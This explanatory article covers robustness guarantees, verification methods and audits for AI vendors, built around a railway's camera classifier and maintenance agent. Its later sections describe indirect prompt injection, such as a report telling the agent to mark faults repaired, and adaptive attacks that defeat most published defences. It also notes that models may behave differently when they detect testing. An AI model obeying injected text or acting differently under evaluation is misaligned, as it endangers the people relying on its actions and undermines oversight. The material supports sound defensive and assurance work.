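# Requiring robustness guarantees and third-party security audits from AI vendors

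## What would an AI vendor be asked to provide?

An AI vendor is a company that builds artificial-intelligence systems or sells access to them. Its customers, and the governments of the places where it trades, can ask for a robustness guarantee and a third-party audit as evidence that a system works and will keep working under bad conditions or attack. A robustness guarantee is a mathematical or statistical statement about how often a system goes wrong, or about which disturbances cannot make it go wrong. A third-party audit is an examination against stated criteria by a body independent of both vendor and buyer, ending in a signed report. The guarantee covers the behaviour of one piece of software, while an audit can also examine the company, including who can copy the model, which tests the staff ran but never published, and who approved the release.

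How much a vendor can honestly promise depends heavily on what it sells. The running example is two purchases by an imaginary railway operator.

### A railway buys two systems

The first purchase is a camera classifier, which labels each frame from a camera on the front of a train as "obstacle" or "clear". The second is a language-model agent. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text, and an agent is a language model that can take actions. This agent reads reports from drivers, track workers and the public, and issues maintenance orders.

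The classifier can fail by missing an obstacle or by raising a false alarm. The operator has to limit both errors, since a classifier that reported an obstacle in every frame would miss none but would keep every train from moving. Fog, low sun or a dirty lens might cause either error. In an attack, somebody causes the error deliberately, for instance by disguising an object on the track so that the classifier reports "clear". Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cite well-known cases from road transport in which altered images led vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs or sent autonomous vehicles into oncoming lanes. An attacker might also want to cause false alarms, to stop trains.

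The agent fails when it sends a crew to the wrong bridge, closes a line for no reason, or files a report of a cracked rail without acting on it. Attacks on it take two forms, and the simpler is a false report. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in north-west England, a photograph that appeared to show major damage to a bridge in Lancaster spread on social media. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's track, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while inspectors checked it, and 32 services ran late, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). The earthquake had not caused any damage, and the photograph was apparently made with AI.

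It isn't obvious what a maintenance agent should have done if it had received the same photograph. In *Railways*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, the British rail minister defended the stoppage on the grounds that Network Rail had put safety first and treated the image like any other unsolicited, unconfirmed report (Hendy, 2025). By that standard, an agent that closed the line and called for an inspection would have acted correctly, even though the picture was fake. Many of the agent's decisions can't be labelled right or wrong in advance, as most of the classifier's frames can, so it is hard even to count its failures.

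The other attack on the agent has no close counterpart in the camera. A report may contain a sentence telling the agent, for example, to mark every open fault on a line as repaired. The model receives the operator's instructions and the report together as text, and it may follow the planted instruction. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker works through material that the system reads, whereas in a direct attack the attacker is the system's user.

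### Why the buyer cannot simply inspect the model

A buyer of conventional software can ask for the source code and pay an engineer to read the rules it follows, though the work is tedious. The camera classifier's source code is of little help because it mostly describes how to multiply and add long lists of numbers. The classifier's response to a picture of a fallen tree depends on those numbers, called weights, which no programmer wrote. A training procedure adjusted them to correct mistakes on a large collection of example images. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the inner workings of such models as "poorly understood". Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model represents concepts internally, has advanced enough that some developers use it to supplement their tests. But in *The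 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) still thought it unclear how much practical value it adds over simpler methods.

Auditors cannot test every input. The number of possible 100 by 100 pixel greyscale images, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than 24,000 digits. More generally, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send queries must guess which ones are relevant, and that this has proved an unreliable way to find the failures that typical test sets miss.

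However, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an AI system is easy to query repeatedly, and that its answers are direct evidence of how it would behave in use. An operator could show the classifier a million frames overnight, which would be impossible with a human lookout. This is a real advantage for the camera but less of one for the agent, because language models can now often detect that they are being tested, and a result is less trustworthy if the model behaves differently in a test.

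The vendor can't interpret the weights either, but unlike the buyer, it knows which images went into the training data, which tests earlier versions failed, what its own staff found when they tried to break the system, and how well it guards the weights against theft. It also has commercial reasons not to disclose this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores major AI companies on what they disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the 37 in its first edition in 2023.

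Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a company's statements about its system draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility, while outside assessors may be credible but often lack the access they need. They think publishing everything would not solve the problem, because some details would help attackers and others take an expert to interpret. They also expect the market to put cautious vendors at a disadvantage, since a careless vendor can make the same claims without paying for as much safety work. Several of them work for organisations that carry out or promote outside assessments, so they have a stake in seeing these adopted. Their point about incentives doesn't depend on their authority, though, and it applies just as well to a firm selling railway cameras as to the developers of the most capable general-purpose models they write about.

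### What "robust" means

Robustness is how well a system keeps giving correct or safe outputs when its inputs are disturbed, unusual or chosen by an attacker. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that researchers usually split this into two problems. Natural robustness concerns changes that nobody intended. The paper gives the example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine. The new images look slightly different from the training data, and the model's outputs may shift. The same might happen to the railway when it replaces its cameras. Adversarial robustness concerns inputs that somebody altered to cause an error.

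The EU's AI Act uses "robustness" to mean resilience against errors and faults, and covers deliberate attacks under "cybersecurity". A contract that required only "robustness" in the Act's sense could therefore leave out attacks.

An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Let f(x) be the class that the classifier assigns to image x, and let the distance between two images be some measure of how much they differ, such as the largest change to any single pixel. The classifier is robust at x within radius r if f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ within distance r of x. If the classifier gets x right, any x′ within that radius that has the same true label but a different output is an adversarial example.

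The definition covers whether an answer changes, not whether it is correct. A classifier that answered "clear" to every image would satisfy it for every r, so a robustness claim means little without an accuracy claim. The choice of r matters as much. A tarpaulin over a boulder changes thousands of pixels by a large amount, so a guarantee for a small r would not cover it. For the agent, there is no obvious way to measure distance, because adding the word "not" to a report is a tiny edit that should change the response.

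Anyone who states a guarantee therefore also has to state a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can see, change and spend. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker can do little more than send it inputs, and there are many levels of knowledge in between. Analysts study the white-box case mainly to see how a system holds up against the worst adversary. For the camera, the threat model has to specify whether the attacker can tamper with the video signal or only place things beside the track, and whether he could buy the same product and practise on it. For the agent, it has to specify who can file a report, because if any member of the public can, an attacker can write part of the agent's input.

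The operational domain is the written description of the conditions and inputs for which a system is approved. The classifier's domain might specify a camera model, a maximum speed and a range of weather, and the agent's might list the channels that reports come through and the orders it may issue on its own. The vendor promises nothing outside the domain and so has a reason to define it narrowly. A buyer ought to read it before any of the figures.

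### Ranking the evidence

A vendor can support a claim of robustness in several ways, and they establish very different things.

A vendor's own statement is the weakest evidence it could be asked to provide. It shows that the vendor was willing to make the claim, which counts for more if a false claim would have legal consequences.

The next item is a benchmark result, which is a score on a fixed set of tasks. It shows how the system did on those tasks, but not whether it will do as well elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. If the classifier scored 99.9% on a public collection of track images, the operator would still want to know how many of them showed snow. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the test can adjust the system's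 answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw.

In red teaming, people with permission try to make the system fail. They look for the worst case, whereas a benchmark measures the typical one. One successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but finding no failures proves little, since bugs often escape detection, particularly when the team has limited access or resources. Results also vary with who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they make and what tools the model can use. A report of "no serious findings" is therefore informative only alongside an account of how hard the team tried.

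A statistical bound extends beyond the tested cases. The examiner draws test cases at random from the operational domain, counts the failures, and concludes that with probability at least 1−δ the true failure rate is at most ε. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound is a statement of this form. It holds for future inputs if they arise in the same way as the test cases did. It doesn't cover an attacker's inputs, because an attacker can search for the ones that cause failures, even if they are one in a million.

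The strongest evidence is a mathematical proof that no disturbance of a defined kind and size changes the output. Such a proof covers every attack within those limits, however ingenious. Cryptography often relies on proofs of security, but Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, so engineers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work. Narrower proofs are possible for small disturbances to a particular classifier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that quantitative bounds and formal proofs cannot yet give strong assurance about how the most capable general-purpose models behave. Its contributors hope for standards closer to those for jet engines and nuclear reactors.

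This ranking is by certainty, not usefulness. A proof that no one-shade change to the pixels can flip the classifier's answer has no bearing on the tarpaulin, while a red team that spent a week beside the track with tarpaulins might find the problem on the first day. A sensible operator would ask for both. The stronger kinds of evidence also depend on the weakest, because somebody has to vouch that the proof concerns the version on sale, or that the test frames were a random draw. If only the vendor vouches for this, the buyer is again relying on the vendor's word.

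### Who examines, and what to call it

The obvious thing to request is an examination by an outsider, but the request can be misunderstood. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, found that people often use "auditing", "red teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. A railway that asks for "an evaluation" may receive a benchmark score when it wanted an inspection of the company.

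An evaluation tests what a model does, and red teaming is the adversarial kind. Bogen observes that red teaming to find unforeseen harms needs a broad group of testers who can try whatever they like, while red teaming to check a particular safeguard may need specialists and a fixed protocol. An audit compares the examiner's findings with stated criteria, and may include evaluations. An audit of the agent's vendor might include a red-team exercise, interviews and a search of the company's incident records. Certification is a decision, usually based on an audit or tests, that a product meets the requirements for a defined use. It differs from what mathematicians call a robustness certificate, which is a proved statement about a model and involves nobody's approval.

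Specialists define "audit" differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for a check on outcomes, mostly after deployment, and "assurance" for a wider review that also covers how the developers built the system. Brundage and colleagues would call both "audits". It is better for a buyer to list what the examiner must look at than to rely on either term.

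In a first-party review the vendor examines itself, in a second-party review the buyer examines the vendor, and in a third-party review someone independent of both does so. The vendor's own staff have access to the system but also a conflict of interest, while outsiders tend to have neither. The railway's engineers would fall somewhere in between. They have good reason to look for faults, but they probably have little experience of attacking language models and may by then want the project to go ahead. Independence is also a matter of degree. Bogen asks who decides which systems the examiner sees, what questions the examiner may ask, and whether the findings are made public. An outside firm is only weakly independent if the vendor can suppress its report.

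### Two levers

A vendor will rarely volunteer all this evidence, so someone has to require it. In procurement, the buyer does this by making the evidence a condition of the contract. The condition binds only vendors that want the contract, but it can be very exact. The railway can specify its own lines, its own threat model and the rate of missed obstacles it will accept. Whether a vendor agrees depends on how much the buyer's business is worth to it. A firm that depends on selling railway cameras will probably comply, while a large language-model company with many other customers may decline and lose little. Governments buy on a larger scale, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments make audits of the most capable systems a requirement in public procurement, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence.

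Regulation binds everyone in scope, whoever the customer is. It can protect people who sign no contract, such as passengers and people living beside the line, and it stops a vendor from selling an unexamined system to a less demanding buyer in the same market. It also spreads the cost of audits, which only the responsible companies would pay if audits were voluntary.

Regulation can secure commitments from a very large vendor that a single customer, such as a railway, could not, but it tends to be less precise than a contract. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including medical devices and software for university admissions, to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues explain that the Act leaves it to technical standards to define that level. A contract can specify the required level as a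 number.

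## What can be proved about the robustness of a classifier?

A contract could specify a perturbation radius r. To certify an image x at radius r, the vendor has to prove that the classifier gives every image within distance r of x the same label as x. Even a tiny radius includes far more images than anyone could test, so the proof has to cover all of them at once.

A radius means little unless the vendor also states how it measures distance. Suppose an image is a list of values between 0 and 1, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Under the maximum distance (ℓ∞), the distance between two images is the largest change to any single value. A radius of 1/255 lets an attacker change every value by up to one step on the usual 8-bit brightness scale. The Euclidean distance (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few values a lot or many values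 a little. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes. A radius of 1 covers every image under the maximum distance, but under ℓ1 it limits the total change to the equivalent of turning one value from 0 to 1.

### Searching for a counterexample

The simplest neural networks consist of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results, and passes on the total z if it is positive and zero otherwise. Engineers call this last step a ReLU and write it max(0, z). The final layer produces one score per class, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest score.

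Everything in such a network is linear except the ReLUs. If an engineer knew which ReLUs were positive, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and linear programming, a standard and fast method, could find out whether any permitted input gives another class the top score. An exact verifier therefore works by cases:

1. It writes down the constraints: the input lies within r of x, the network's equations hold, and some other class scores at least as high as the original one.
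2. It picks a ReLU and considers separately the case where z is positive and the case where it isn't. It repeats this until each case is linear.
3. If any case has a solution, that solution is a counterexample. If none has, the classifier is robust at x within radius r.

With n ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ cases, and for n = 300 that number has 91 digits. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a solver that avoids most of them. The solver lets the ReLU equations be temporarily false, repairs them one at a time, and splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. It also calculates limits on each node's value, which may show that a ReLU is always positive or always zero. After the solver had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, these limits often settled the rest.

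The team tried the solver on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had been using a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes and were exploring whether 45 small networks, together under 3 megabytes, could replace it. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network might still misbehave between the simulated points.

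Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. They proved a different property for 41 networks, which took about 110 hours of computing, but the solver ran out of time on the other four. It also found an input for which one network's advice contradicted the lookup table. They then tested robustness at five points. At one point, the advice stayed the same throughout a radius of 0.1, which took about four hours to prove. At another, it stayed the same within a radius of 0.025 but not 0.05.

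The result about aircraft directly ahead is more useful than a robustness certificate because it rules out a wrong answer, while a certificate rules out only a changed one. The proof was possible because the inputs have physical meanings, so an engineer can write "directly ahead" as a range of angles. Nobody knows how to write "there is a tree on the track" as a range of pixel values, so for the railway's camera, a verifier can usually prove only that the label stays the same.

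### Passing bounds through the layers

Later tools rely less on splitting and more on bounds. They start with the range of each input value and use it to calculate a range for each node in the first layer, then the second, and so on up to the scores. If the lowest possible score of the original class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the proof is complete.

The ranges computed by interval arithmetic can be much too wide. For example, a toy network might have one input x between −1 and 1, two nodes that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output that adds them. Each node ranges from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic puts the output between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1 because the two nodes are never positive together, but interval arithmetic doesn't account for that relationship.

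Linear bounds preserve the relationship between values that depend on the same input. For x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, so the sum of the two functions is never more than 1. In a real network, even linear bounds are often too loose to determine whether the classifier is robust. An incomplete verifier then returns "unknown", while a complete one splits a ReLU into its two cases, calculates tighter bounds for each, and keeps splitting if necessary.

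### How large a network can be

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network, but every known method for deciding whether one exists must, in the worst case, work through a number of cases that grows exponentially with the size of the network. A method that was fast in every case would also give a fast solution to thousands of other problems that researchers have been unable to solve quickly for decades.

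The proof turns a type of logic puzzle called 3-SAT into neural networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to make all of them true together. The network represents true as 1, false as 0 and "not a" as 1 − a. For each clause, it uses one ReLU to compute 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)), which equals 1 if at least one of a, b and c is 1, and otherwise equals 0. It then adds up the results, so its output equals the number of clauses exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. Additional nodes force the inputs to be close to 0 or 1. A verifier that always answered quickly could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

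Trained networks tend to be easier to verify than this worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen tools performed on standard problems. Three of them settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a time limit of under two minutes per question. The table gives the results of the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting. "Parameters" are the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly its weights.

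| Networks | Parameters | Permitted change | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of the five inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Every value, by 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Every value, at five radii | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor-object classifiers | 0.5–7.4 million | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
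| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network in the table and the tool proved every case, but some of those cases let the attacker change only a single pixel. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller, yet the tool failed on 77 of 200 cases. Their layers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and the test excluded images that a simpler method could certify. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) puts the limit of exact methods at a few thousand neurons, and gives this as one reason to prefer statistical certificates that cover a whole population of inputs. The competition shows that this limit is too pessimistic for some networks when the changes are small, though these networks are still far smaller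 than the largest models in use.

Two rows are directly relevant to the railway. The traffic-sign classifiers do a job much like the track camera's, and no tool proved any of them robust on any of the images tested, even at the smallest radius. The indoor-object test covers camera movement, which matters on a train. Nearly all of its proofs succeeded, but they were for movements of only about a hundredth of a millimetre.

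The tools themselves can be wrong. The organisers penalised eight of the thirteen, including the winner, for at least one incorrect answer or missing counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but the scoring detects a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The designers had also filtered out most images with a known attack. In addition, a proof about exact numbers may not hold for the rounded arithmetic that a computer performs. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that separate software can check. Until then, a buyer has reason to ask for a second tool's answer.

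### Limiting sensitivity by design

A vendor can avoid much of this search by building a network whose sensitivity it knows in advance. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L × d. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting certificate: if the top score exceeds the runner-up by m, no change with a Euclidean size below m/(L√2) can alter the label. For a network with L = 1 and top two scores of 4 and 1, this limit is 3/√2, or about 2.1. The classifier calculates both scores anyway, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation.

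An ordinary network built from standard layers (other than attention layers, which transformers use) has a Lipschitz constant L, but nobody knows its value. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit on L, but this is usually so high that the certified radius is too small to be useful. Engineers therefore design each layer to have a constant of 1 and train the network to produce large margins between scores. Such networks used to do badly on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. *LipNeXt* (2026) extended the approach to models with around a billion parameters and improved on earlier certified accuracy on ImageNet by 8% at a radius of 1 and by 3% at a radius of 36/255.

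### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with almost any classifier because it uses only the classifier's outputs. It turns a base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in x, runs f on the noisy image, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. It then outputs the label that f returned most often.

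Let p be a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote. Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the same label everywhere within a Euclidean radius of

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

for p above one half. Here Φ(t) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below t standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this, so that Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

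The formula can be understood by picturing the noisy copies as a cloud around x. If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the cloud moves with it and mostly overlaps its old position. The winning label loses the most copies when f assigns it on one side of a flat boundary and the attacker moves the image straight toward the other side. Even then, the label's share of the copies drops only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). This holds regardless of how f works or what the attacker knows.

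With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. If a change is spread evenly over the image, the certificate covers up to 1.16/388, or about 0.003, per value. That is about three-quarters of one brightness step, which is 1/255, or about 0.0039. If the change is confined to a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, the certificate covers about 17 steps per value, which would look like a faint smudge. It doesn't cover turning one pixel from black to white, because that change has a Euclidean size of √3, or about 1.73.

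The vendor can only estimate the winning label's true share from a finite number of votes. If all n votes go to the same label and the allowed probability of error is δ, the best lower bound on that share is p = δ^(1/n), because a smaller share would have produced a unanimous vote with probability below δ. The number of votes therefore limits the radius that can be certified, however good the classifier is. With σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the limit is 0.75 for 100 votes, 1.23 for 1,000, 1.60 for 10,000 and 1.91 for 100,000, so each tenfold increase in computing raises it by less than the one before.

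Each certificate also has a probability of up to δ of being wrong. If a vendor certified 10,000 images with δ = 0.001 for each, up to ten of the certificates could be wrong on average. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier g, so a vendor that certified g but shipped the base classifier f to save computing time would have delivered a product with no certificate.

For a given p, a larger σ increases the radius but makes the noisy images harder for f to classify. With σ = 0.5, the noise typically changes each pixel value by half the distance from black to white.

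### What certification costs

Researchers usually report certified accuracy at a stated radius, which is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which it has a certificate of at least that radius. The networks in the next table come from the 2026 competition report. Their designer trained them for certification, using current methods, and then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet of somewhat larger ones in 200. The radii use the maximum distance.

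| Images and radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Networks trained without certification exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network trained to be certified against changes of up to eight brightness steps was nearly 40 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, and it was both correct and certified on only about a third of the images. A railway would be unlikely to accept that loss of accuracy, since its cameras will encounter bad weather and dirty lenses far more often than attacks.

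*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 86.1% at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at a radius of 3, up from 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. These figures can't be compared with those in the table, which uses a different distance. The method also makes certification nearly ten times faster. It replaces much of the sampling with calculations on a linear approximation of the network around each image, whereas the argument for ordinary smoothing needs no approximation. A buyer should ask how the vendor has bounded the approximation error before treating such a figure as a proof.

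The amount of computation depends on the method. A Lipschitz-bounded network needs one run per image. Smoothing needs hundreds or thousands, although a vendor can spread them over many processors. Exact checks can take many minutes per image, and about 5% of the 60,000 checks in the full version of the experiment above hadn't finished by the time limit.

### What a certificate leaves open

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that certificates guarantee less than they appear to. The certified radius is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently, whether or not the current label is right. Researchers often describe it less strictly, as a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. But if a classifier mistakes a fallen tree for a shadow, that wrong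 label can still be certified.

An image can therefore get a certificate even after it has been attacked. If the attacker has pushed the image far enough into the region of the wrong label, every small change from there leaves the wrong label in place. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate cannot be used to tell whether an attack has taken place. They also see a risk in issuing one, because an attacker who can read the certified radius can skip searching within it.

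They also object that the usual certificates cover too few attacks. A small rotation of an image changes many pixel values, so a certificate is unlikely to cover it. Certificates also do not cover theft of the model or backdoors, which are behaviours that somebody plants during training and later triggers with a chosen pattern. Even when an attacker makes only small changes, those changes may be small by a different measure of distance from the one the certificate uses. A Euclidean radius of 1.16, as converted above, amounts to only three-quarters of a brightness step per value. The authors fear that the word "guarantee" will lead buyers to neglect other protections.

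The usual reply, which Cullen and colleagues themselves consider, is that partial protection is still protection. This seems right, within limits. Researchers have repeatedly proposed defences that worked against the known attacks and then failed against a better one, whereas no attack can defeat a certificate within its radius.

The objection about images that are already under attack is also weaker than it appears. Suppose an attacker can move an image by at most some distance, and the image that reaches the classifier has a certificate with a radius at least that large. The original image then lies inside the certified region, so it would have received the same label. The label may be wrong, but the attack didn't make it wrong. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds for an attacker limited in this way, so their objection is strongest when nobody knows how far the attacker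 can move an image.

Certified accuracy also partly addresses the problem of wrong labels, because it counts only images that the classifier got right. But it does this only for a test set that somebody has already labelled. Whether the figure holds for new images is a separate statistical question.

Researchers have extended smoothing beyond small changes to pixels. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists versions for rotations and shifts, poisoned training data, and backdoors, so certification can cover these threats too. But each version covers only its own family of attacks, and an attacker can choose a different one. A guarantee about labels also cannot prevent model theft, which depends on how the vendor protects its computers.

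### The track camera

Suppose the railway's vendor offers a certified Euclidean radius of 1.16 on frames of 224 by 224 pixels. If the camera's electronics shifted every value by one brightness step, up or down, the frame would move by 388/255, or about 1.52, which is outside the certified region. The certificate therefore does not cover fog, low sun or a dirty lens, all of which change the picture much more. The classifier could still label the shifted frame correctly, because random noise is far less harmful than a change of the same size chosen by an attacker, and a classifier trained for smoothing has seen a lot of noise.

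The guarantee does cover an attacker who tampers with the video signal and keeps every change too small to see. But unless a driver or another system is watching the same video, an attacker who controls the signal seems to have little reason to keep the changes small, because he could replace the whole frame with a picture of an empty track. The railway would probably gain more from authenticating the signal, so that the classifier accepts only frames that come from the camera. The restriction to invisible changes makes more sense where people look at the images, as they do with medical scans.

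Overall certified accuracy can also mislead. If one frame in 10,000 shows an obstacle, a classifier that labels everything "clear" has a certified accuracy of 99.99% at every radius. The operator therefore needs separate figures for frames with and without obstacles. These are more important with smoothing, which can shrink the regions belonging to some labels and so make accuracy less even between labels, according to research cited in the 2025 paper on majority votes.

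Smoothing would also require 25,000 runs of the network every second on board the train, at 25 frames a second and 1,000 votes per frame. The vendor could certify a sample of frames in advance and use fewer votes in service, but then the frames captured in service would have no certificate.

Calculating certificates during the journey would be most useful for identifying frames that cannot be certified. Cullen and colleagues think that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a buyer can currently act on. If the classifier labels a frame "clear" but cannot certify even a small radius for it, nobody can prove that a slight change to the frame would leave the label the same. The train could respond to such a frame by alerting the driver or slowing down. Whether this was practical for the railway would depend on how often it happened on an ordinary foggy morning.

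## Can anything comparable be guaranteed for language models and agents?

Every certificate for the track camera guarantees that the label stays the same for all images within distance r. The reports that the maintenance agent reads have no natural distance between them. Counting changed characters treats adding "not" as a small edit, though it can reverse the meaning. It also puts "Track's snapped by the old mill" and "Rail fracture, Mill Lane crossing" far apart, though they may call for the same order. There are also too many possible wordings to list. A 20-word sentence with three acceptable choices for each word has 3²⁰ versions, or about 3.5 billion.

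Ideally a model would treat all those versions alike, but models are sensitive to wording. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes to the format of a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time.

A language model's outputs are also hard to verify. The camera has two labels, and a verifier can compare them exactly. A language model can give two good answers that have hardly a word in common, so a judge has to decide whether each answer is acceptable. The judge is often another model, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) warns that such judges can be fooled like any other model. An agent's actions are easier to judge than its prose, because a verifier can check whether it issued an order.

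### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Nasr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack by who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developer has forbidden, such as explain how to build a weapon. In a prompt injection, such as the planted sentence in a track report, an outsider tries to make the model act against its user's wishes.

Jailbreaks are still common. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks in two of four leading models. A universal jailbreak works across a wide variety of harmful requests. Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers, so he has a stake in the subject but also unusual access to the evidence.

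Prompt injection is a greater threat to the railway, because its agent reads text from strangers all day. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accepts that all agents that process untrusted content are exposed to it. A certificate for the camera assumes that an attacker can make only a small change to a genuine image, but someone who files a report with the railway writes all of it, so that assumption fails.

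### Attackers who adapt

Engineers have published many defences against both kinds of attack. Most of the papers that Nasr and colleagues re-examined had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but such papers typically test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks or a weak automated search. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested twelve defences using attackers who adjusted to each one and had plenty of computing power. Some of these attackers were programs that proposed attacks, scored the results and improved on them. Others were people, including more than 500 who joined an online competition. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

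How a defence worked made little difference. Two defences that changed the wording or layout of the model's instructions let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but more than 95% of adaptive attacks. For a model trained on examples of attacks, the attacks' success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four filters that screen text for attacks, the best failed 71% of the time. A defence that relied on a secret check failed 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the check and 95% when the attacker did. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

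These attackers had advantages that a vandal with a grudge against the railway would lack. For instance, the program attacking the filters could see how suspicious they rated each attempt. Nasr and colleagues also accept that filters help block unsophisticated attacks. But a vendor that quotes a near-zero success rate for a fixed list of attacks has not shown that its defence would withstand a determined attacker.

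Adding more attacks to the training data may not help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more prompt-injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may repeat the same attack many times.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that tested complete agents. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly by the user. In a repeat test of a subset of the attacks, most models failed in nearly every scenario within ten attempts.

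A later competition suggests that models have improved. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in its reply to the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers had the advantage of seeing the conversation and knowing exactly which action to aim for, but they had only one turn.

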